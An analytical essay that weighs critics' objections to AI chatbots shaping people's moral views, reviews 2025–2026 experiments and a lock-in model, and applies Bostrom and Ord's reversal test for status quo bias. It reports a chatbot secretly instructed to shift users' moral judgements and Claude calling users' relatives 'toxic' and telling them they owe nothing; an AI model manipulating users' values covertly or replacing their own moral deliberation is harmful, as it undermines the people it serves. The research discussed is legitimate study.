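# Testing objections to AI moral influence for status quo bias

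## What do critics of AI moral influence object to, and why suspect status quo bias?

AI moral influence is a change in a person's moral judgements or values that results from an exchange with an AI system. Most of these systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many people now ask chatbots about marriage, children and what they owe to others. Critics with very different politics dislike the moral answers chatbots give, or the way people respond to them. Some of these critics may have found a sound principle that AI moral influence violates. Others may simply prefer the values that people hold now, or the values of their own side, and it is harder than it seems to tell the two groups apart.

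A hypothetical woman who has fallen out with her mother asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether she owes her mother anything. Claude says no and calls the mother toxic. The woman, who had believed that a daughter has duties to her mother whatever has passed between them, now believes she has none and breaks off contact. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a cluster of similar family quarrels. Users asked "am I selfish" and "do I owe her". Claude called relatives "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users that they "don't owe them anything". Many users then decided to confront their relatives or cut them off, and at least one told Claude "you're better at the moral math".

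These conversations cannot show what the users believed beforehand. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether she is selfish may have half decided already and want agreement. Sharma and colleagues rated the family cluster as moderate, and they found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements, although their method could catch only users who voiced regret in the same conversation. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) offers stronger evidence that views change. It reports an experiment in which more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument, though no comparison group heard counterarguments from a person.

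### Five objections

Suppose the woman's change of mind is real. A critic could object to its direction, its speed, the small number of companies behind it, how it came about, or the fact that its source was a machine.

Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army officer and a senior fellow at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation, objects mainly to the direction of AI's moral influence. In The Washington Stand's *When Children Ask the Machine* (2026), he argues that AI learns mostly from a digital culture "that openly rejects biblical truth" on identity, sexuality and morality, so a teenager who confides in a chatbot receives a moral education from engineers who share none of his values. He fears that the assumptions of Silicon Valley will gradually replace the morals that families and churches hand down.

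Ethan Zuckerman, a progressive scholar of the internet, fears nearly the opposite. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) calls language models "inherently conservative technologies". He draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which people accept the dominant group's values as common sense. Models learn from text posted online mostly by Western, educated and well-off people, and they reproduce the values in it. Their output then goes onto the internet and into the training data for the next models, which makes those values harder to dislodge with each round. He admits that the models' values are closer to his own than to Elon Musk's, but this doesn't reassure him.

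The two fears are compatible, because values long held by the people whose writing the model was trained on may be new to a family in Maginnis's church.

Maginnis also complains that AI has entered people's homes "with a speed that has outpaced both parental understanding and legislative response". This describes how fast a technology spread, so an objection to fast moral change needs a further argument. One possible argument is that parents, churches and legislators can correct a bad moral idea only if they have time to see what it does to people, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can spread the idea before anyone has lived with it. This argument applies to good ideas too, since nobody knows in advance which ones will turn out well.

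Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, raised the worry about concentration at a summit in Athens in May 2026, saying that AI is concentrating information, technology and capital "and thereby centralizing power". He meant power in general, but Public Square Magazine applied his point to chatbots. It wrote that at the handful of companies whose models now answer much of the world's questions, a data engineer decided what counts as a good answer, with helpfulness and engagement in mind. Zuckerman likewise writes that the owners of AI systems have "immense power to shape our worldviews", but his own example complicates this. When Musk disliked the answers of his chatbot Grok, his programmers rewrote its standing instructions, and for a time Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Zuckerman takes the clumsy result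 as a sign of how deeply the model has absorbed the values in its training text. So the owners may be too powerful, and the models may also agree with one another whoever owns them. Breaking up the companies would address the owners' power without changing the texts the models are trained on.

Researchers tend to worry about how AI influences people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. They warn of a vulnerability to "undetected and lasting manipulation of foundational moral values". Their evidence that the manipulation went undetected is weak. They infer that participants did not notice the persuasion because participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that avoided moral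 topics, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

Sharma and colleagues have a different objection to how chatbots influence people, one that applies even when the influence is entirely open. The users in the family quarrels asked for a verdict and accepted it without weighing the matter for themselves, and hardly any pushed back. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so a chatbot that replaces a user's verdict with its own can leave her with less power over her life, even if the verdict is meant to help.

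Other critics object to a machine giving moral counsel at all. Maginnis writes that chatbots have "no conscience, no soul, no accountability before God or man". Christian Daily International's *'An AI neither understands nor feels'* reports that Sixto Porras, a regional director of the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family, tested ChatGPT's limits and warned families against letting algorithms replace empathy and spiritual discernment. The unease extends beyond believers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites earlier research in which people resisted algorithmic advice because the algorithm seemed to lack a human mind.

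McCloskey (2026), in *AI is changing motherhood for the worse*, gives a secular version. She asked ChatGPT whether her boys should share a bedroom, a question she would once have asked her sisters and friends. Within seconds it gave her a precise age range, with no clear evidence behind it. The advice bothers her less than the loss of the phone calls it replaced, because such advice could weaken the networks that mothers have relied on.

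These objections are worth keeping separate because each would permit a different version of the story. If Claude had urged the daughter to visit her mother, a critic of the direction of its influence might have no complaint, but a critic of machine counsel still would. If she had changed her mind over ten years of such conversations, the worry about speed would disappear, but the worry about manner might well grow. If an aunt had said exactly what Claude said, the objections to machines and large companies would not apply, but the objection to handing down verdicts would. Maginnis combines several of these objections in a single column, so answering one of them does not answer him. Combining them also makes it easy for a critic who dislikes the direction to complain sincerely about the manner.

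### The evidence for status quo bias

Most of these objections depend in part on a forecast that people, or whole societies, will be worse off if the influence continues. In *The Reversal Test*, a paper on whether raising human intelligence by genetic engineering would do more good than harm, Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out that we do not know what will happen in the long run, and even if we did, we might not know how good or bad it would be. Judgements about the long run therefore rely heavily on intuition, which is open to bias.

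Bostrom and Ord suspected opponents of enhancement of status quo bias, "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". By this definition, someone who keeps an old car because repairs cost less than a new one is not biased. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, drops "inappropriate" from the definition and argues that a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo can be rational. Under this broader definition, status quo bias would discredit an objection only when it is irrational.

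Bostrom and Ord take their evidence from psychology and economics. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published an experiment in which participants imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle. They could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some participants were also told that a significant part of the money was already invested in one of the four, and that the taxes and commissions on any switch would be insignificant. An option was much more popular when it was described as the existing investment. Attachment is an unlikely explanation, because the investments were imaginary. Some participants may have taken the great-uncle's choice as evidence that the investment was good, which would be reasonable.

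Real customers behave in a similar way. In a 1991 study, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the service they already had. Some customers had much more reliable service than the rest. Of these, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one. Customers who already had the reliable service were thus about ten times as likely to choose it as those who did not.

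Such results may have explanations other than bias. A household that has lived with power cuts for years may have arranged its life around them. When the goods are real, people may also become attached to them. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and could then trade. About 90 percent kept their gift, although about half should have received the one they would otherwise have liked less. Bostrom and Ord grant that the students may have become fond of what they held, and that this need not be irrational.

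Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, probably explains a good deal of status quo bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. Only 22 percent chose the same programme when the options were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die. Nearly every change brings some losses along with its gains, so people who overweight losses will tend to prefer the status quo. Omission bias, the habit of judging harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing, has the same effect. Bostrom and Ord count loss aversion as one source of status quo bias. They concede that irrationality is hard to prove and base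 their case on the whole body of studies, including further experiments that ruled out switching costs and the effort of thinking as explanations.

Nobody in these studies was choosing a moral view, so applying the findings on mugs and electricity to morals is an extrapolation that supports only a suspicion. Still, the critics' wording fits that suspicion. Maginnis writes of the "gradual erosion of human judgment", McCloskey of advice that could "chip away" at mothers' networks, and Teng and colleagues of a shift that could "erode foundational moral values". They all describe the change as a loss, and people are most likely to overrate how bad a change is when it is described that way. The woman who broke with her mother may have lost a sense of duty and gained some peace from a parent who treated her cruelly. A critic who mentions only the duty has not weighed the loss against the gain.

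The suspicion fits some critics better than others. Zuckerman complains that AI keeps present values in place, so he cannot be objecting out of a preference for them. Maginnis's case is less clear. By his own account, the wider culture has already turned against the morals he defends, so he is hardly attached to its status quo, though he may be attached to the status quo at home and in church. Nebel suggests that if a person would keep a preference after learning that its object was not the status quo, the preference probably has another source. Maginnis would presumably want biblical morals even in a society that had never had them. If so, his objection to the direction of AI's influence rests on a belief about which morals are true, and a reply to him should address that belief.

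### What a finding of bias would settle

If status quo bias lies behind someone's feeling that AI moral influence will end badly, that weakens or removes the feeling's value as evidence of harm, but it isn't evidence that the influence is harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman starts out 50 percent confident that the influence is harmful. If she would feel alarm 80 percent of the time when it is harmful and 20 percent of the time when it is harmless, then feeling alarmed should raise her confidence to 80 percent. If she is so biased that she would feel alarm 80 percent of the time in either case, her alarm carries no information and she should stay at 50 percent. With a milder bias, which produces alarm 60 percent of the time when the influence is harmless, she should end up at about 57 percent. In none of these cases should her confidence fall below 50 percent.

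Arguments that do not depend on the feeling are unaffected. Whether Zuckerman's feedback loop operates does not depend on how he feels about it, and the question of who answers for a chatbot's advice remains regardless of why Maginnis raised it. Bias returns wherever an argument requires somebody to judge how much a loss matters against a gain. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant for such judgements. A person who thinks a change would be bad has to say what she thinks of a change in the opposite direction.

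Supporters of AI moral influence can be biased too. Bostrom and Ord note that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. Like the critics, someone who welcomes AI moral influence because they expect it to bring moral progress is making a long-run forecast largely by intuition.

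## Can AI push moral views in either direction, or hold them still?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that similar chatbots can move people toward opposite moral views, at least in the short run, depending on the instructions researchers give them. This makes it useful to ask a critic to imagine AI moral influence running the other way. If chatbots could only make people more permissive, the reversed case would have little bearing on objections to real chatbots. There is much less evidence that AI could hold a whole society's views in place, and it comes mainly from a mathematical model.

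### Pushing in opposite directions

The clearest evidence comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. The researchers built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from rule-based ethics, in which some acts are wrong however much good they do, and the other from outcome-based ethics, in which the right act is whatever does the most for everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

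The researchers could have learned little from a simple count of answers, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing or care little about the extra lives. They therefore used a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, which scores outcome-based and rule-based ethics separately, so that either score can rise without the other falling. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does a lot of good, so the two kinds of ethics disagree about it. In the other half, it does too little good to justify the harm, so both reject it. A person's outcome-based score is the share of the low-benefit harms she rejects minus the share of the high-benefit harms she rejects. Her rule-based score is the share of the high-benefit harms she rejects, divided by one minus her outcome-based score. If she rejects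 nine of the ten low-benefit harms and four of the ten high-benefit ones, she scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for outcomes and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for rules.

Each group moved toward its model's ethics and showed no significant change on the other score. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the outcome-based score. A gap of 0.90 puts the average member of one group above about 82 percent of the other group. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which correspond to about 70 and 77 percent. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, and both groups answered the same questions three times, so practice and random drift are poor explanations for the gaps.

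The researchers think that the participants had internalised the models' arguments, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so people may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the model's help. In that case, the experiment shows a lasting change in 20 judgements, but not necessarily in anyone's ethics. The researchers also say that outcome-based views held up better, because only the rule-based score fell significantly over the two weeks. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, from 0.60 to 0.37 and from 0.60 to 0.44 on a standardised scale, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

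Teng and colleagues used one chatbot to push moral views in both directions. Their 53 participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work. After each rating, participants had a five-minute conversation and then rated the scenario again. Four of the conversations were about the scenario, and the other four were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to raise mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot was instructed to raise aggravating factors, such as foreseeable harm. Among the 26 participants who initially gave low ratings, these rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8.

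This design can confuse persuasion with regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift toward the middle when people are asked again. The starting rating fixed the direction, so the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a woman would usually give the nepotistic manager a 6, but gives him an 8 on a day when her own boss has annoyed her. Two weeks later she will probably give him something closer to 6, whether or not a chatbot has talked to her about it. The average rating in the neutral conversations hardly moved, but that doesn't rule the problem out, since high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out.

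Teng and colleagues saw this and split the neutral-conversation ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly over the few minutes of a conversation, while the ratings the chatbot argued against did. So the immediate effect looks real, though for leniency it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The two-week effect is less certain, because the chatbot may have only brought forward a fall in ratings that was coming anyway. By then, the high ratings from the neutral conversations had also fallen, without any moral argument. Teng and colleagues infer that the persuasion lasted because the persuaded ratings held steady between the second and third measurements while the neutral ones fell, but a fall brought forward would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether the persuaded ratings fell further than the neutral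 ones between the first measurement and the last, and Teng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

There is also no good evidence for the abstract's claim that the effect grew over the two weeks. The abstract gives the largest effect, at follow-up, as 2.069 standard deviations, while the main text gives 2.269 for the same result. Either would be enormous for a shift of a point and a half on a nine-point scale. The printed figures appear to be the standard deviations of the participants' changes, which are used to calculate effect sizes. For stricter judgements, dividing the average changes by these standard deviations gives effects of 0.79 straight after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later. For more lenient judgements, the effects are 0.54 and 0.51. Unlike the printed figures, these values fit the paper's own significance tests. In the larger group of 47 people whom the chatbot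 had pushed toward leniency, the same calculation gives 0.61 and then 0.64. The effects are still respectable, but they stayed roughly level over the two weeks.

A half-point shift in how someone judges a manager's favouritism is some way from a change in foundational moral values, which is how Teng and colleagues describe it. They chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale and felt only moderately sure about, so that judgements could move either way. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

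Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, avoided the problem with starting ratings by choosing the direction at random. They asked 336 Americans whether the United States should spend more or less on defence, before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three had the same facts about the budget, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. Compared with the neutral chatbot, each of the other two moved preferences in the direction of its framing.

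But some participants moved away from the chatbot's position. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts to defence spending, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. So a chatbot may be able to push a group's average view either way, but not each member's. Defence spending is also a political question, although the framing appealed to values such as pacifism. And 178 of the 514 people who signed up did not finish or had too short a conversation. If those who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the average shifts are too high.

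### Do people weigh the reasons?

If people change their moral views only when a chatbot gives them good reasons, it should be harder to push them toward a mistaken view than toward a sound one, because there would be fewer good reasons for the mistaken view. If people go along with whatever a chatbot recommends, both pushes should work about equally well, and much would depend on who chooses the model's principles.

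Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas to try to find out which of these happens. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. In the first of three experiments, 189 people in Britain read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants trusted the philosopher more than the AI but followed both about equally.

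That result bears on Teng and colleagues' suggestion that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people. Their study had no human persuader to compare with the chatbot. Landes and colleagues found no sign that labeling moral advice as "AI" makes it more or less persuasive, but they compared only labels and measured only immediate effects.

A chatbot's track record made no detectable difference either. In the second experiment, some of the 490 participants first asked questions of a chatbot designed to give useless advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. When this chatbot later gave advice on the laptop dilemma or a similar one, it changed people's answers about as much as a chatbot that had been sensible throughout.

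The third experiment tested whether the reasons given for a recommendation matter. Each of 663 participants received the selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops are known to become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200. The version without reasons restated the dilemma at length. The recommendation moved people no further with good reasons than with none. Across those two groups, the average answer went from 25 to 17, on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points toward generosity, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong.

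The "good reasons" in the third experiment may have added little that people could use, because the main reason for selling the laptop online is the extra $100, which the dilemma already mentions. The bare recommendation may have prompted people to reconsider what they already knew. A fairer test would use a dilemma in which the chatbot's reasons were both good and new. Still, people's responses to the absurd reasons show that they read the advice with some attention, so a chatbot's makers could not push them toward just any view.

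Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found that the effect of advice could depend a good deal on its direction. In the first of his four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students at a German university, faced a series of dilemmas. Some saw a few sentences of advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and others saw none. Rule-based advice from the AI raised the odds of a rule-based choice by 75 percent, which for a typical participant and dilemma means an increase in probability from about 42 percent to about 56 percent. Advice from the human expert had almost exactly the same effect. Outcome-based advice had no significant effect under either label.

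Wolff suggests that people readily accept advice that agrees with common norms and resist advice to break them. If he is right, AI could more easily push people toward conventional morality than away from it. But the outcome-based model in *Morally Programmed LLMs* moved people at least as much as the rule-based one did, and in the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice moved people more than generous advice. The result from Landes and colleagues is weak evidence against Wolff, since people tend to start near the generous end of the scale and have less room to become more generous. The result from *Morally Programmed LLMs* is harder to dismiss, but the format may explain why it differs from Wolff's. His participants read a fixed paragraph, whereas the people who talked with GPT-4o had two or three exchanges about each dilemma, so the model could answer their doubts. Some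 of Wolff's dilemmas also fit the labels poorly, such as a choice between a train and a bus. The best guess for now is that brief advice works better when it agrees with what people already accept, and that a conversation can overcome some of their resistance to other advice.

### AI as a brake

Chatbots might also slow moral change, for instance by making people warier of it. The second experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* hints at how. In it, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with the rule-based model, with the outcome-based model or alone. Neither model discussed politics. The participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and said how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies came from both the left and the right, including abortion rights, a ban on private gun ownership, the death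 penalty and the torture of terrorists.

The rule-based model strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which was associated with less support for the new policies. The researchers estimate that this shift lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies and agreement with 10 of them, mostly by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based model had no comparable effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

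The researchers explain the drop in support by omission bias and status quo bias. They think voting for a new policy feels like doing something that may be wrong, while leaving the law alone does not. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every policy on the list was new. A person who takes rules seriously may oppose torture or compulsory organ donation whether or not the law already allows it. If half the participants had voted on repealing the same policies instead, status quo bias would have increased support for keeping them, while a principled objection to torture would not have. The estimates also cover only one way the chatbot could affect votes, so they don't measure the difference in support between people who talked to the rule-based model and people who talked to nobody.

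A second thing that could slow moral change is the loop Zuckerman fears, in which each model's output helps to train the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea. Lock-in here means a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

In their model, a chatbot and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new measurement, with some random error, and tells the chatbot her current estimate and how confident she is in it. The chatbot pools these reports, much as companies train real chatbots on what users write and prefer. It then announces the pooled estimate, and each person combines it with her own measurements.

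She mistakenly treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, even though her own earlier opinion went into it. Because the answer seems to confirm her opinion, she becomes more confident. She reports that greater confidence in the next round, and the chatbot's next answer reflects it too.

Whether this echo fades or grows depends on three numbers. N is the number of parties, counting the chatbot, so there are N − 1 people. λ₁ is the weight the chatbot puts on each person's report, and λ₂ is the weight each person puts on the chatbot's answer. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a weight of 1 means taking their belief as seriously as one's own. Suppose each person's confidence goes up by one unit. The chatbot adds up the N − 1 reports and multiplies by λ₁, so its confidence goes up by (N − 1)λ₁. Each person then multiplies that increase by λ₂, so one trip around the loop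 turns one unit of confidence into (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, although nobody has learned anything.

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1, the echo shrinks with every trip, the new measurements outweigh it, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the group fails to converge on the truth. It becomes increasingly certain of whatever answer errors in the early measurements favoured, and later measurements carry too little weight to correct it.

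With 100 people and one chatbot, N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and a unit of confidence grows to about 6.7 units after ten trips. At 0.09, the product is 0.81, and about 0.12 of a unit is left after ten trips. So the group still locks in when the people and the chatbot each discount the other's reports by almost nine-tenths.

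Having millions of users makes the condition easier to meet only if the weights stay the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and the chatbot's weights may shrink as well. If the chatbot simply averaged the 100 people's opinions, giving each a hundredth of full weight, the product would be 100 × 0.01 × λ₂ = λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. How seriously to take the theorem therefore depends largely on how companies use people's opinions to train chatbots, which the model takes as given.

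The model makes other simplifications. The people in it never talk to one another, and nobody realizes that the chatbot is repeating their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues grant that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire without learning from people, would work against lock-in. The model also concerns a quantity with a true value. People who doubt that moral questions have true answers can still accept its prediction that opinions will converge and harden, but they have no grounds for calling the shared opinion false.

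In the model, a group can lock in to an answer that few of its members gave at the start. Views may therefore move a long way before they settle, and the model does not predict that present values will survive. This happened when Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit forum on questions such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy played an expert that read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people revised their views in light of it. On all four questions, the range of opinion collapsed toward one end of the scale. For example, opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all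 were close to 0.9.

This simulation is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and never gave them new evidence. Real people also learn from relatives, newspapers and their own experience, and they get bored of an expert who keeps saying the same thing. The simulation does show that the loop can work with opinions expressed in words as well as with numbers.

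### What users typed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. For most of their analyses, they excluded about 98,000 conversations that shared an opening with many others and came mostly from software using the site. They extracted the concepts discussed in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, a score that should fall if users' concerns were narrowing. They paid most attention to the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

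Over the year, the diversity of these moral and political concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers counted concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because users learn to use more of a chatbot's capabilities. They doubted that people moving certain tasks from one model to the other could explain such a large difference on moral and political topics.

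Under the feedback model, diversity should fall further each time the website switches to a newer version of GPT, because newer versions have learned from more recent human text and so add another round of feedback. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three switches that the researchers could test. With other measures, the result for one switch was unclear. The researchers also followed the heaviest 1 percent of users, controlling for individual differences and the passage of time. All six versions of that analysis pointed to lower diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

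Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it also needs caution because the score measures what people wrote about, not what they believed. If a thousand users all ask about abortion, the score is low even if half think it is murder and half think it is a right. The score could also be high among users who agree on every moral issue, as long as they write about many different ones. A fall in diversity is consistent with lock-in, but it could also happen because many users were discussing the same war that month.

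### From conversations to societies

The experiments that moved people's views lasted a few weeks at most, and in nearly all of them researchers had designed the chatbot or its advice to favour one side. Ordinary chatbots influence people without such instruction, as Claude may have done in the family quarrels that Sharma and colleagues found, but those conversations include no measure of what the users believed beforehand. WildChat covers a year of ordinary use but has no measure of users' beliefs at all.

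Adding up individual shifts won't show how a population's moral views change. Teng and colleagues warn that even subtle effects could accumulate across billions of users. That is possible if the chatbots all lean the same way. But if one company's chatbot makes people slightly stricter and another's makes them slightly more lenient, a country's average view might stay the same while its citizens' views diverge. People also discuss what a chatbot has told them with friends and family, who may talk them out of it or pass it on. An experiment on isolated individuals misses both this social influence and the combined effect of different chatbots.

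A better study would measure the same people's moral views repeatedly over several years, starting before they used chatbots much, and compare them with similar people who took up chatbots later or not at all. The chatbots would have to be ones that nobody had told to persuade. Even then, it would be difficult to tell whether AI had slowed moral change. If views barely moved in five years, researchers would still need to know how far they would have moved without AI. The comparison group couldn't fully show this, because its members would also be reading chatbot-written text every day.

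## How does the reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord explain the reversal test through the example of genetic enhancement, assuming a safe, affordable way to raise human intelligence. Even then, many people expect the long-term consequences to be bad. Opponents of enhancement had suggested that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete harder and invent worse weapons, that parents would become less accepting of their children, and that the enhanced might oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would be good to lower people's intelligence, if there were a safe way to do it. The reversal test generalizes this seemingly perverse question.

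1. Pick out the parameter, meaning the quantity that somebody proposes to change. Here it is average intelligence.
2. Ask the critic whether the proposed change, a small rise, would have bad consequences overall. If she says no, there is nothing to test.
3. Ask her about a change in the opposite direction, a small fall.
4. If she thinks the fall would be good, she is not defending the present level, and the test gives no reason to suspect her of status quo bias.
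5. If she thinks the fall would be bad too, ask her why neither a rise nor a fall could improve on the present level.
6. If she has no good explanation, suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present level.

Bostrom and Ord expect that the great majority of people who oppose a rise in intelligence will reach step 5. They point out that almost nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent.

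### Why the present level is unlikely to be the best

Someone who rejects both a rise and a fall in a parameter believes that society is at a local optimum, a level from which every small change makes things worse. The table gives an invented example in which the parameter has twelve possible levels, each scored for how good its consequences are.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
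|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Only levels 3 and 9 are local optima. From each of the other ten, a step in at least one direction makes things better. A society placed on this curve at random would have a one in six chance of being at a local optimum, and the chance shrinks as the steps get smaller. If each step is divided into ten and the curve stays smooth, there are still two local optima, but among 111 values, so the chance is about one in 55. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if the present value of a continuous parameter happened to be a local optimum, unless something had steered it there. A local optimum also need not be very good. Any single step from level 3 makes things worse, yet level 9 is nearly twice as good.

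A critic has to do more than list dangers because, away from the curve's peaks and troughs, small steps in opposite directions have roughly equal and opposite effects. Suppose that if average intelligence fell by one point, society would lose ten units of good through slower science and worse decisions, and gain four because people would be less easily bored and less able to build weapons. The net loss would be six. Raising average intelligence by one point should then add about ten units and take away about four, for a net gain of six. A critic who thinks that the extra point would also do net harm has to explain why the curve peaks at exactly the present level. Repeating that smarter people would build more dangerous weapons doesn't explain this, because less intelligent people would presumably build weaker ones, and she has already decided that this benefit wouldn't make up for the losses.

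Søren Holm, a bioethicist whom Bostrom and Ord quote, doubted that a widespread rise in intelligence would help anyone, because intelligence improves a person's social status only while others have less of it. He asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. But if status were all that mattered, a uniform fall in intelligence would harm nobody, since everyone would keep their place in the ranking. Few people believe such a fall would be harmless, so few can object to enhancement on the basis of status alone.

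A critic who gets stuck at step 5 may still be right. Her two judgements are hard to hold together, but the test doesn't show which one she should give up, and she could in principle decide that a fall would be good after all. With intelligence, most people are so sure a fall would be bad that they have more reason to doubt the other judgement. She may also be able to explain why both judgements are true, and Bostrom and Ord accept that natural selection, transition costs or the risk of disaster can sometimes provide the explanation. The test settles only who has to give it. People normally expect whoever proposes a change to justify it, but a critic who rejects change in both directions has to justify her position too.

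Bostrom and Ord do not always keep to this modest version. When they state the test, they conclude that a critic who offers no explanation has given us "reason to suspect" bias. Later they write that the "indictment" of bias stands, and they infer that if someone's considered judgement changes after the test, bias must have affected it before. This does not follow, because the question about lowering intelligence may remind her of benefits she had overlooked. Her earlier judgement would then have been ill-informed, but not necessarily biased.

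### Height and lifespan

The test does not favour every change. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller, and think this might well do no net good. Making everyone four inches shorter presumably wouldn't either. Someone who opposes both changes can explain why without claiming that people are now the ideal height. Builders, tailors and carmakers work to the present range of heights, so a change in either direction would be expensive, and being taller has no obvious benefit when everyone else is taller too. (Holm's point about status fits height much better than intelligence.) Bostrom and Ord admit that the example is unrealistic. Real populations have grown taller as nutrition has improved, and the inconvenience could hardly justify the medical risks of stopping that growth.

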